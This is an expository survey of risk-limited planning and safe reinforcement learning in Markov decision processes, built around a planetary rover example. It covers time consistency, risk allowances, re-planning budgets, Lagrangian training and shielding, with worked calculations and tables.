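A designer with a hundred rovers can send fifty by the Ridge and fifty by the Road without randomising. *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* (Tsai, Phalakarn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the mass reading of a probability, which describes how a population divides, from the chance reading, which describes a random event such as a coin toss.

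The probabilities in a policy may need a different interpretation from those in the transitions. When a gambler splits a sum of money between several games, the policy's probabilities are shares of the money, but the transition probabilities are the chances of each result. When an examiner picks one test paper at random for all candidates, the policy's probabilities are the chances of picking each paper, but the transition probabilities are the known shares of candidates who will get each grade on that paper.

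A rover's transitions are random, so it may or may not survive. The fleet can carry out the half-and-half policy in several ways. The figures below assume that disasters are independent once the routes are fixed.

| How 100 rovers choose | Expected disasters | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty take each route | 0.5 | 0.395 |
| Each rover tosses its own coin | 0.5 | 0.394 |
| One toss decides for all | 0.5 | 0.317 |

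For a rover picked at random from the fleet, the risk is 0.005 in every row, but the methods differ in how the outcomes cluster. If one toss decides the route for the whole fleet, there is an even chance that every rover takes the Road, where no disaster can happen. If the coin selects the Ridge, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. With a single toss, the number of successes will be close to 80 or close to 90, whereas the other two methods give about 85. An operator who has promised about 85 deliveries should split the fleet. An operator whose programme would end after any loss might prefer the single toss.

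A fixed split also changes who bears the risk. The average over the fleet is within the limit, but fifty rovers, known in advance, face twice the permitted risk and the other fifty face none. If the rovers carried crews, the fifty crews assigned to the Ridge could reasonably complain, whereas with a random draw every crew would face the same risk before the draw. A risk limit for a fleet should therefore specify whether it applies to each mission or to the average.

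Requirements on the whole fleet can also be much harder to check. Tsai and colleagues ask whether a population can reach a target distribution, such as 85% of the rovers being at the site at the same moment, with more than a given probability. The corresponding question for a single agent and a target state can be answered in polynomial time. The population problem is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP) when the policy splits the population among actions and the transitions are random. If instead the policy chooses actions at random and the transitions split the population among next states, no algorithm can solve every case. A designer can avoid these problems if the requirement can be stated for each mission separately.

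### Doing without randomness

Designers have practical reasons for wanting deterministic policies. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Delgrange and colleagues add that randomisation makes runs harder to reproduce and therefore to debug, that it is often unwelcome in medicine, and that manufacturers want every unit of a product to have the same design.

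One disadvantage of requiring a deterministic policy is lower performance. In the extended rover problem with a risk limit of 0.0145, the randomised policy reaches the goal with probability 0.9405. The best deterministic policy within the limit takes the Ridge and calls for help if stranded, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.90. The loss is likely to be smaller in a model with many minor decisions, because deterministic policies then have more ways to come close to the limit.

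Restricting the agent to deterministic stationary policies also makes planning computationally harder. Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether any such policy meets two probability thresholds is NP-complete. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a given total. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the total is 10, the agent first moves at random to one of three states, with probabilities 3/16, 5/16 and 8/16, and there it chooses between targets X and Y. It must reach X with probability at least 10/16 and Y with probability at least 6/16. A deterministic stationary policy would have to choose X in states whose numbers add up to exactly 10, and no combination does. A randomised policy can meet both thresholds by choosing X with probability 10/16 in every state, and Y otherwise.

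These problems can sometimes be solved in practice despite their difficulty. The ones that Delgrange and colleagues tested often had more than 10^10,000 deterministic stationary policies, too many to check one by one. They used mixed-integer programming, which adds yes-or-no variables to a linear program, and computed trade-off curves for 13 benchmarks, including models with tens of thousands of states.

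For runs of a fixed maximum length, McMahan's algorithm finds a deterministic policy, which may use memory, that meets a limit on an expected total and comes within any chosen margin of the best deterministic policy. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the inverse of the margin. The algorithm adds to each state a demand, the expected reward that the agent must still secure. If a rover with a demand of 0.94 takes the Ridge, the route itself supplies 0.90. The remaining 0.04 has to come from the 9% of runs in which the rover gets stranded, so its demand in that state is 0.04/0.09, or about 0.44. Calling for help supplies nothing, so the rover must try to free itself. The algorithm looks for the way to meet each demand that adds least to the limited total, and saves time by rounding the demands but not that total.

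This guarantee covers a risk limit, because the probability of entering a disastrous state is an expected total. It doesn't cover two constraints at once, as when a designer fixes both p and δ and then minimises travel time. It also doesn't cover a limit on the probability that a running total, such as fuel use, exceeds a budget. Under such a limit, even finding a deterministic policy that meets it is NP-hard.

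A deterministic policy can sometimes use randomness in the environment instead of tossing a coin. Suppose the state includes a temperature reading whose last digit is equally likely to be odd or even. A rover that takes the Ridge after an even digit and the Road after an odd one follows a deterministic policy, with the same goal probability and risk as the coin toss. Engineers can reproduce its choice from the log, although logging the result of a real coin toss would make debugging just as easy. Neither method lets anyone predict the route in advance.

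## Keeping to the risk limit as events unfold

Suppose that in the extended rover problem only the Road is open and the risk limit δ is 0.02. The rover plans to take the Road and free itself if stranded. As before, this plan has a goal probability of 0.98 and a risk of 0.02, which just meets the limit, so the designer approves it.

Once the rover gets stranded, the rest of the plan is the attempt to break free. This has a risk of 0.10, five times the limit, although nothing unforeseen has happened and no estimate has changed. A planner that reapplied the limit of 0.02 would let the rover try with a probability of only 0.2, or never if the policy had to be deterministic. Calculated from the start of the plan, trying with probability 0.2 gives a goal probability of 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.836 and a risk of 0.004.

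### Why Bellman's principle fails

Bellman's principle holds that the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from every state the policy reaches. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time consistent if the rest of it is optimal at every stage, given the history so far. The rover's plan is not time consistent if the designer keeps asking for the highest goal probability with a risk of at most 0.02.

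Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, trace the difficulty to the order in which the planner averages over next states and applies a penalty for risk. Any treatment of risk can be seen as a penalty that depends on the probability of disaster. Ordinary dynamic programming works if averaging the risk over the next states and then applying the penalty gives the same result as applying the penalty in each next state and then averaging. A fixed penalty of L per unit of risk meets this condition, since 0.02L = 0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.10L. A limit of 0.02 does not, because it amounts to a penalty of zero for risks up to 0.02 and infinity above that. The result is zero if the planner applies this penalty at the start, but infinity if it does so after the first step, because one of the two next states has a risk of 0.10.

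An agent with a fixed disaster penalty below 9 would therefore try to free itself whether it decided at the start or when stranded. To plan exactly under a limit, Wang and Gros have to add a function to the state, which makes the computation much harder.

### Haviv's example

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives the standard example. The agent starts in state x and moves with equal probability to state y or into a group of states it can never leave. At y it chooses between actions a and b, each of which leads to another such group. Some states in each group are bad, and the expected share of time the agent spends in bad states must not exceed 0.125.

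| Group | How the agent gets there | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance from x | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Action a at y | 10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Action b at y | 20 | 0.10 |

Judged from x, action a gives a share of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, which just meets the limit. Action b gives 0.15, which exceeds it, so the agent must choose a. Judged from y, action b has a share of 0.10 and earns twice as much as a, so b is best. Rechecking the limit therefore makes the agent bolder here, whereas it made the agent more cautious in the rover problem.

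In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) connect the example with a definition by Shapiro, under which optimal decisions should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. An agent at y can't enter group 1, yet group 1 is the only reason to reject b.

Keeping the limit at 0.125 in every state does not remove the conflict. If the policy must meet the limit from both x and y, the agent can only choose action a, so at y it still gives up reward because of group 1. If the agent treats y as a new problem, it chooses b, and the share judged from x is 0.15, which is over the limit.

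### A limit on every run

Haviv fixes this by applying the limit to each run instead of to the average over runs. The share of time spent in bad states must then stay within 0.125 with probability 1. A policy that meets this requirement from x also meets it from every state it can reach, so the agent never has a reason to revise its limit.

In Haviv's own example, however, no policy meets the new requirement, because half of all runs enter group 1 and have a share of 0.20. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. With group 1 exempt, action b is acceptable from both states. This restores consistency, but the overall share, judged from x, rises to 0.15. The change is sensible if the limit is meant to judge the agent's choices, but bad if the total harm has to stay within 0.125.

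Requiring any risk limit below 1 to hold on every run is a drastic remedy. It rules out disaster altogether, because a single run either includes a disaster or does not. The rover would have to call for help whenever it got stranded, and its goal probability would fall to 0.80.

Limits that apply to every run make more sense when harm comes in small units, such as scrapes to the chassis. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) adds the remaining damage budget to the state. Each unit of damage lowers the budget by one, and any further damage after the budget reaches zero counts as failure. The agent can then follow a stationary policy in the enlarged model.

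### Changing the limit at each state

Chong and colleagues also show that the original policy remains optimal if the limit changes as the run goes on. When the agent reaches state y, its new limit is what remains after subtracting the share of risk that belongs to the other possible states, divided by the probability of reaching y:

limit at y = (δ − P(not y) × risk if not y) / P(y).

In Haviv's example this gives (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.20) / 0.5 = 0.05, which permits only action a. For the stranded rover it gives (0.02 − 0.80 × 0) / 0.20 = 0.10, which permits the attempt to break free. The agent stores its current limit and loses no performance compared with the plan approved at the start. The limit changes along the way, but the Lagrange multiplier, which is the penalty per unit of risk, stays the same.

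The formula uses the original policy's risk in the states the agent did not reach, so a planner needs that policy before it can calculate the new limits. The planner can therefore use the formula to justify continuing with a plan, but not to find one.

### Carrying a remaining risk allowance

Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, use the same idea for planning. The state includes a remaining risk allowance r. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also assigns an allowance r′(s′) to each possible next state s′, and these assignments must satisfy

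immediate risk + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) × r′(s′) ≤ r.

On the Road, the rover begins with r = 0.02. It assigns 0.10 to "stranded" and 0 to the goal, which uses exactly the whole allowance, since 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.02. The Bellman equation holds again in the enlarged model because two visits to "stranded" with different allowances are now different states. The agent again does as well as it would with the best plan from the start. This takes more computation, because the allowance can take any value in a continuous range and the planner also needs the smallest allowance that any policy could keep to from each state.

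Chow and Pavone also derive a simple rule for an agent that already has an optimal plan. The agent changes the allowance by as much as the plan's risk has changed. Getting stranded raises the plan's risk from 0.02 to 0.10, so the allowance rises by 0.08. The allowance stays the same on average.

They illustrate this with a lottery adapted from a problem in Chong and colleagues' paper. A person wins with probability 0.1 and wants to keep the overall probability of bankruptcy to at most 0.3.

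| Result | Choice | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win | Save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose | Squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose | Save | 10 | 0.2 |

Chow and Pavone's answer is to save in both cases, which gives an average satisfaction of 12. But the correct solution to their equations is to squander after a win and save after a loss. This policy has a bankruptcy risk of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is within the limit, and an average satisfaction of 14.

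Chong and colleagues use the lottery as an objection to their own changing limits, which let the winner squander money because winning is rare, not because a winner can afford it. The same thing can happen to the rover. If the Road stranded it only once in 50 trips, a limit of 0.02 at the start would become 0.02 / 0.02 = 1 in the stranded state, and the rover could then do something certain to end in disaster.

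### Demanding safety from every state

A designer who finds that unacceptable can require the risk to be within the limit from every non-disastrous state. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2022) requires this of a deterministic policy. In each state the agent should take the best-performing action among the safe ones, or the least unsafe action if none is safe.

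The obvious algorithm for this can fail to converge. In one example, the agent chooses between left and right and moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. Left leads towards failure, and right leads towards a second state, from which the agent may reach the goal or come back. Every step carries a penalty, so the agent prefers left, which tends to end the run sooner. The risk limit is 0.85, which is far too high for any real system but convenient for the example.

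If the current policy is always to go right, going left once and right thereafter has a risk of about 0.82. Going left therefore looks safe, and the algorithm switches to always going left. But that policy has a risk of about 0.89, so the algorithm switches back to always going right and keeps alternating between the two forever.

Recursive constraints stop this by never readmitting a rejected action. Lee and colleagues calculate the risk of failure within one step, then two, and so on up to N steps, and permit an action only if it passes the test at every length. The list of permitted actions can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. They compared this method with the obvious algorithm on a grid with a cliff, where half of all moves went in a random direction. For a wide range of limits around 0.8, the obvious algorithm kept switching policies and reported some unsafe ones as safe,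 while the recursive method settled on a policy and broke no limits.

Some of the lost performance in the two-state example comes from requiring a stationary policy. An agent with just one bit of memory could go left on its first visit and right on every later one. Its risk would be 0.82 at the start and 0.59 on later visits, both within the limit.

The approaches compare as follows for the rover on the Road with a limit of 0.02.

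| Approach | What the agent stores | What changes when the rover gets stranded | Goal probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing limit | Current limit | The limit rises to 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Remaining allowance | Allowance, as part of the state | The allowance for "stranded", 0.10, takes effect | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Same limit in every state | Nothing | Nothing | 0.836 | 0.004 |
| Recursive constraints | Permitted actions for each state | Nothing | 0.80 | 0 |
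| Limit on every run | Nothing, if any disaster is too many | Nothing | 0.80 | 0 |

Requiring the limit to hold in every state can lose all the reward if some state has no safe action. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives an example equivalent to a risk limit of one half. One action is a gamble that leads with equal probability to a state where the agent can earn a reward of 1 with no risk, or to a state where failure is certain. The other action is safe and earns nothing. If the limit applies only at the start, the gamble just meets it and earns 0.5 on average. If the limit applies in every state, the agent has to avoid the gamble and earns 0. Similarly, a rover with a broken radio could not take the Road under a limit of 0.02 in every state, because its only action when stranded has a risk of 0.10.

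### A fresh allowance at every re-planning

Many robots plan only a short distance ahead, carry out the first step, and plan again from wherever they are. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. If each new plan has the same risk limit as the last, the total risk can be far higher than intended.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, show how much higher. Suppose that the risk over T steps should be at most α and that each plan covers N steps. A natural allowance for each plan is its proportional share, αN/T. But a plan may place this whole allowance on its first step and promise to take no risk afterwards. The agent carries out only that first step and then makes a new plan, which may do the same. Over T steps the risks can add up to

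T × αN/T = αN,

which is N times the intended limit. With α = 0.01, T = 100 and N = 25, each plan may have a risk of 0.0025, and the step risks can add up to 0.25. The probability of disaster would be slightly lower, about 0.22, because a disaster ends the run.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who faces two sharp curves and wants a crash probability of at most 0.1. Both curves are safe at 70 mph. Taking the first at 100 mph carries a crash probability of 0.1, as does taking the second at 90 mph. The driver plans to take the first at 100 mph and the second at 70 mph. After surviving the first, the driver replans with a new allowance of 0.1 and takes the second at 90 mph. The total crash probability is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Replanning with only the remaining allowance would have prevented this, since the first curve would have used it all.

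This is different from requiring the limit to hold in every state. The policy of taking both curves fast has a risk of 0.19 from the start, so it would fail that requirement. The driver goes wrong by evaluating a plan they will not carry out.

#### The risk-budget method

Huang and colleagues give their planner a starting risk budget, and it subtracts the risk of each action as it goes. This includes the risk of a collision at the next step and of a collision during an emergency stop begun from there. If no plan fits the remaining budget, the vehicle stops, and they count a stationary vehicle as safe. By the sum bound, the total risk cannot exceed the starting budget plus any regular top-ups.

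Unlike Chow and Pavone's allowance, the budget never rises after bad luck. A stranded rover would still have a budget of 0.02, too little for an attempt with a risk of 0.10, and would have to call for help. In exchange, whenever the planner finds a plan, the risk from then on is within the remaining budget plus future top-ups.

In the first simulation, a truck had to pass another vehicle that was turning left at a junction. Huang and colleagues set a risk limit of 0.01 for the whole manoeuvre and ran 1,000 trials of each planner.

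| Planner | Collision rate | Driving cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once and never re-plans | 0.007 ± 0.003 | 24.68 |
| Fresh allowance at each re-planning | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 24.18 |
| Fresh allowance, optimistic forecasts | 0.015 ± 0.004 | 23.87 |
| Risk budget | 0.010 ± 0.003 | 24.02 |

The N-fold excess is a worst case and did not occur here; the ordinary fresh-allowance planner had the fewest collisions. The scene contained only one dangerous event, and this planner was cautious because it forecast the other vehicle's path as if no further observations would arrive. The planner with optimistic forecasts assumed the most likely future observations and exceeded the limit, though by little more than the margin of error. The risk-budget planner used almost exactly its allowed risk, but its driving cost was less than 1% below that of the ordinary fresh-allowance planner.

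In a second simulation, with three vehicles and a limit of one in a million, the risk-budget planner had a larger advantage, with a cost 9.6% lower than the fresh-allowance planner's. No planner had a collision in 1,000 trials, but that is too few to test such a low limit. The guarantee depends on the proof and on the model of the other vehicles. Huang and colleagues also ran the planner on a real truck, with simulated obstacles. The planner started with a risk budget of one in 100,000 and gained one in a million per step, so over 100,000 steps the guarantee would allow a total risk of about 0.1.

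### Nested requirements

A designer can also limit how often the agent gets into dangerous situations, whether or not they end in disaster. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, a shielding algorithm for such requirements, use formulas of the form

P≥q [G P≥0.6 [G ¬unsafe]].

The formula's inner part is true in states from which the agent will stay safe forever with probability at least 0.6. The whole formula requires that, with probability at least q, the agent never leaves such states. An operator might want a human to take over in states where the inner part is false, so the formula limits the probability of reaching one. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) introduced CPCTL, the logic used to write these requirements.

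For the rover, let the inner part require a risk of at most 0.02, so that its probability bound is 0.98. A rover that takes the Road and always tries to free itself meets this limit at the start but not once it is stranded. It gets stranded with probability 0.20, so it stays in acceptable states with probability 0.80. It therefore passes if q = 0.8 and fails if q = 0.9, although it would meet a single limit of 0.02 applied only at the start. With q = 0.9, the rover can try to free itself only one time in five when stranded, which keeps its risk there at 0.02.

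The nested requirement includes the single limit, because "always" covers the first state and so the risk at the start must be at most 0.02. The outer probability also limits the chance that the risk rises above 0.02 later.

Setting q = 1 forbids disaster altogether, rather than limiting the risk to 0.02 from every state. The probability of staying safe is 0 in a disastrous state, so every run that ends in disaster violates the inner part of the formula. A designer who wants the same positive limit in all other states has to exempt the disastrous ones.

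To plan for such requirements, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the state with a promised probability for each part of the formula. After each action, the agent assigns new promises to the possible next states, and their average must be enough to keep the current promise. This is another form of Chow and Pavone's allowance, with one number for each nested probability.

### Judging at the start or at every state

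The argument for judging a policy only at the start is that this measures the overall risk, which the designer is responsible for. If a thousand rovers each start with a 0.02 risk of being lost, about 20 will be lost, whether the danger is spread evenly or falls on the few that get stranded. Judging the policy again at every state can also leave some of the permitted risk unused.

*A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of plan. A precommitted agent sticks to the plan it made at the start. A naive agent makes a new optimal plan at each stage without foreseeing that it will change its mind. An equilibrium agent foresees its later decisions and plans around them. In the extended rover problem, with all three routes open and a risk limit of 0.02, the three agents behave as follows.

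| Agent | Route | Tries to free itself | Goal probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Ridge | Always | 0.981 | 0.019 |
| Naive | Ridge | One time in five | 0.916 | 0.012 |
| Equilibrium | Ridge 55%, Shortcut 45% | One time in five | 0.940 | 0.020 |

The equilibrium agent predicts that it will act cautiously when stranded, so it uses its spare risk allowance on the Shortcut. It ends up with a higher risk and a lower goal probability than the precommitted agent.

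One argument for judging risk at every state is that a limit applied only at the start places almost no restriction on what the agent does in unlikely situations, as the lottery winner example shows. Those may be the situations in which people most need protection. Someone standing next to the stranded rover faces a risk of 0.10, even though the rover was unlikely to get stranded. The same objection applies when a random choice between policies selects the riskier one.

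Judging the risk at every state also depends less on the model being accurate. If the Road strands the rover with probability 0.40 instead of 0.20, the precommitted plan has a risk of 0.04, twice the limit. A rover that keeps the risk in the stranded state to 0.02 has a total risk of 0.008. This rover also needs no record of the past, so it can restart after a fault without knowing how much of its risk allowance is left.

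Time consistency alone is not enough to justify a plan, because a designer can make almost any reasonable plan consistent by choosing the later criteria to fit it. For any policy that no other policy uniformly improves on, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* constructs measures of risk for the later stages that make the policy time consistent.

Limits on quantities other than a probability give a further reason to look at later states. Chow and Pavone describe an agent that must keep the variance of its total cost below 25. It first incurs a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability. If it then adds 10 in either case, the total is 10 or 20 and the variance is 25, which is too high. The agent can meet the limit by adding 20 instead of 10 after a first cost of 0, which makes the total always 20 but wastes 10 whenever the first cost is 0. A limit on the probability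 of disaster does not reward this kind of waste.

A designer can combine the two. The rover on the Road could have a limit of 0.02 at the start and a looser limit of 0.05 in every later state that is not itself disastrous. It would then try to free itself half the times it got stranded. Its goal probability would be 0.89 and its total risk 0.01, and nobody near it would ever face a risk above 0.05.

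## Learning to meet the requirements and showing that they are met

Most of the planners described so far start from known transition probabilities. A rover on new terrain has to learn a policy from trial runs or a simulator, and its designer then needs evidence that the policy stays within the risk limit.

### Raising the penalty until the limit holds

In a constrained MDP, the right penalty for disaster is the Lagrange multiplier λ, but a learner doesn't know its value in advance. Lagrangian training searches for λ while the policy improves. In each round, the learner adjusts the policy to increase P(goal) − λ × P(disaster), estimates the new policy's risk and updates the penalty:

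new λ = max{0, λ + step size × (risk − δ)}.

The penalty rises while the risk is above the limit and falls while it is below.

This example uses the basic rover problem with δ = 0.005, a step size of 20 and a starting penalty of 0. It assumes that the learner always finds the best route for the current penalty, knows that route's risk exactly and breaks ties in favour of the safer route.

| Round | Penalty λ | Route | Risk |
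|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0 to 3 | Shortcut | 0.03 |
| 8–72 | 3.5 to 9.9 | Ridge | 0.01 |
| 73 onwards | 10 and 9.9 in turn | Road and Ridge in turn | 0 and 0.01 in turn |

The penalty reaches the correct value, 10, and stays close to it. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it applies to the average as the number of rounds grows. The average risk is 0.012 after 72 rounds and 0.0055 after 1,000, and it never quite falls to 0.005. The policy from the last round sends the rover along only one of the two routes, so to get the half-and-half policy, the designer has to save the policies from the later rounds and pick one at random.

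If the rover drives 100 real missions in each round, the first 72 rounds cause 86 disasters on average, compared with 36 for a policy exactly at the limit. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, accept that this kind of algorithm ensures safety only once it has converged. Starting with a penalty of 20 would avoid the early disasters here, but only because this learner already knows that the Road is safe, which a real learner would have to find out by trying the routes.

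A real learner also has to estimate the risk. On the Ridge, 37% of 100-mission rounds include no disaster, and after each one the learner lowers the penalty even though the true risk is twice the limit. Larger steps reach the right range sooner but can overshoot it. With a step size of 2,000, one round on the Shortcut raises the penalty from 0 to 50, and five rounds on the Road bring it back to 0. This cycle repeats, and the rover never takes the Ridge. The average risk is 0.005, as required, but the average goal probability is 0.828 instead of 0.85.

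### A transition too rare to see

When a goal has no deadline, no fixed number of samples is enough to guarantee a nearly optimal policy. Suppose the rover can take a rough track, which leads to its site with probability 0.5, or wait at an automatic gate that opens with probability β at each step. A rover that keeps waiting is certain to get through if β is positive, however small, but waits forever if β is 0. A learner that has watched the gate stay shut for a million steps cannot rule out a β of one in 100 million, because such a gate would stay shut that long 99% of the time.

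If the learner sends the rover to the gate with probability q, its goal probability falls short of the best possible by q/2 when β is 0 and by (1 − q)/2 when β is positive. At least one of these shortfalls is always 0.25 or more. Watching the gate for longer makes the values of β that cause this problem smaller but does not eliminate them.

The gate simplifies an example from Wagner, Witzman and Ong's *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (2025). They credit the general result to earlier work by Alur and colleagues and by Yang, Littman and Carbin. The result covers ω-regular goals, which include temporal-logic requirements on runs of unlimited length, and it holds even without a second requirement such as a risk limit. The learner that Wagner and colleagues first proposed estimates the transition probabilities from samples and solves a linear program for the estimated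 model. They prove that any breach of the constraint and any shortfall in the goal probability shrink to 0 as the samples accumulate, but they don't prove how many samples this takes.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the rover has only 1,000 steps and the gate's chance of opening at each step, β, is one in 100 million, the gate opens in time with probability 0.00001, so a learner that overlooks it loses almost nothing. Without a deadline, rare hazards cause the same problem as rare opportunities. If a cliff has a one in 100 million chance of a rockfall at each step, a rover that parks below it forever is certain to be hit eventually, although a million steps of observation would probably show no rockfall.

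A later version of the paper gives a finite number of samples under two further assumptions. The learner must be able to sample any action in any state, as a simulator allows, and it must know an upper bound B on the transient time. This is how long the agent can take, on average, to settle into a group of states that it never leaves. Wagner and colleagues then need about

B/ε²

samples of each action in each state, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With high probability, the policy's goal probability is then within ε of the best, and it breaks the constraint by at most ε. They prove that no algorithm can do much better. The result covers goals to reach, with a requirement to reach another target or to avoid unsafe states.

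At the gate, knowing that B is 1,000 rules out every positive β below 0.001, because waiting for such a gate would take more than 1,000 steps on average. About 3,000 samples without an opening are then good evidence that the gate never opens. Small risk limits require many more samples. If δ is 0.001, the designer might want ε to be 0.0001, and with B = 10 the formula gives about a billion samples of each action in each state. Since the policy may still exceed the limit by ε, the designer should train it with a limit of 0.0009.

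If the agent has to keep returning to a place, such as a charging station, the number of samples grows by 1/β, where β is now the smallest positive probability of any transition within a group of states that the agent can move around in forever. A bound on the transient time is not enough. If the charging station is behind the gate and the rover can come back out, a rover waiting at the gate is already in its final group of states, so the transient time does not include the wait for the gate to open.

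A designer who knows neither quantity can increase the assumed B as the data grow. Wagner and colleagues suggest setting B to the fourth root of the number of samples and ε to 1/B. With 10,000 samples, the learner assumes that B is 10 and aims for an ε of 0.1. With 100 million, it assumes 100 and aims for 0.01. The assumed B eventually becomes large enough, but nobody can tell when, so the guarantee is again asymptotic.

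### Shields that limit the risk of every run

A designer who already knows the dangerous parts of the environment can keep the agent within its limit from the first training run. The method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* works as follows:

1. For every state s, compute an upper bound u(s) on m(s), the least achievable risk.
2. Add a risk allowance to the state, starting at δ.
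3. Whenever the agent acts, have it assign an allowance of at least u(s′) to each possible next state s′.
4. Permit only those mixtures of actions for which the average of the next allowances is no more than the current one.
5. Train the agent inside these restrictions with an ordinary learning algorithm.

The allowance resembles Chow and Pavone's, but here it restricts a learner instead of helping a planner find the best policy. In the first step, value iteration starting from 0 approaches m(s) from below, so if it stops early, the shield may let the agent into a state where it can no longer stay within its allowance. The method therefore uses interval iteration, which computes lower and upper bounds on m(s) and stops when they are close together.

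In the extended rover problem with δ = 0.0145, the immediate danger on the Ridge uses 0.01 of the rover's allowance and leaves 0.0045. The stranded state then has an allowance of 0.0045/0.09 = 0.05, so a stranded rover may try to free itself up to half the time. If the learner explores the Shortcut, the shield limits it to at most 48% of trips and makes the learner mix it with a safer choice, such as the Road. With a broken radio, the least achievable risk is 0.019, so no shield exists for this limit, and the designer finds this out before training.

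Every policy that the shield permits meets the limit, including the poor ones at the start of training. If the bounds u(s) are exact, the best permitted policy is also the best of all policies that meet the limit. However, the limit applies to each run separately, so with a limit of 0.01, the expected number of disasters over 10,000 training runs can be as high as 100.

The designer has to know the safety dynamics (the transition probabilities that affect the risk) but does not need to know the rewards. Leaving out details that do not affect the risk can make the computation much smaller. In a version of Pac-Man, for example, the bounds depend on the positions and directions of the player and the ghost but not on which coins are left. Even so, the model had more than 100,000 states, the most of the six test environments. The risk limits in these environments ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The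 shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than two standard constrained learners, one of them Lagrangian, in every environment. It had an advantage, though, because the other two were not given the safety dynamics.

#### SC2

SC2, the algorithm of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, extends the method to nested requirements, which also limit how often the agent enters states with poor prospects. The state includes the promised probabilities and a yes-or-no mark for whether each part of the formula holds. Before training, the algorithm computes which combinations of promises the agent can keep from each state.

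The earlier requirement was that, with probability at least 0.9, the rover on the Road never enters a state where its risk exceeds 0.02. To meet it, the outer promise in the stranded state must be at least 0.5, since 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the rover can keep that promise only if the inner promise there is at least 0.98. These promises restrict a stranded rover to trying to free itself one time in five.

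As in the earlier shield, the restriction applies to the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, not just to the actions themselves. During training, a neural network proposes these probabilities along with promises for the next states. If the proposal is not permitted, SC2 blends it with one that is known to be safe. For example, if the network proposes that the stranded rover always try to free itself, SC2 can blend this with always calling for help, at a ratio of one to four. The learning algorithm explores by sampling from the network's output, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that choosing at random among permitted proposals also meets the requirement.

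SC2 also needs the transition probabilities that affect safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it on a data-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and two sizes of Pac-Man. In each, the agent had to stay, with probability at least 0.5 or 0.9, in states from which it could expect to remain safe with probability at least 0.6. Even the stricter version allows a total risk of 0.1. They averaged the rewards over three training runs, or five for the larger Pac-Man, and did not compare SC2 with other learners. The tests therefore show that SC2 runs on problems of this size, but not how much its restrictions reduce the reward.

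#### Learned estimates of risk

Some methods estimate the risk during training instead of calculating it beforehand. In *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, a trained predictor estimates the risk at the edge of the planner's search tree, and a linear program keeps the estimated total within the limit, even when the agent explores. If the predictor is wrong, the policy can exceed the limit. For example, if it estimated the risk of breaking free as 0.05 when the true risk was 0.10, a rover with a limit of 0.0145 would try to break free every time it was stranded, and its true total risk would be 0.019.

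### Learning to reach the goal cheaply without a model

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) train an agent without a model, using only its own runs. The agent should have a probability of at least p of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state, and should meet this requirement at the lowest expected cost.

The method, RAPCPO, is built around a function V that gives a lower bound on the success probability. Scaled so that the goal has value −1 and unsafe states have value 1, it satisfies

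V(s) = max{h(s), min{g(s), γ E[V(s′)]}}.

Here h is 1 in unsafe states and −1 elsewhere, while g is −1 at the goal and positive elsewhere. The designer can make g smaller near the goal to give the learner useful feedback before its first success. Pan and colleagues prove that whenever V(s) is negative, the probability of success from s is at least −V(s).

Discounting can make this bound very loose. Suppose the Road takes 50 steps and γ is 0.99. A success after 50 steps counts as 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so the certified probability is 0.605 × 0.80 = 0.484. A designer who requires p = 0.5 would reject the route, although it succeeds with probability 0.80. Pan and colleagues therefore divide by the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the number of steps. In this example, that gives exactly 0.80. However, the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound, and neural networks estimate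 both parts of the ratio.

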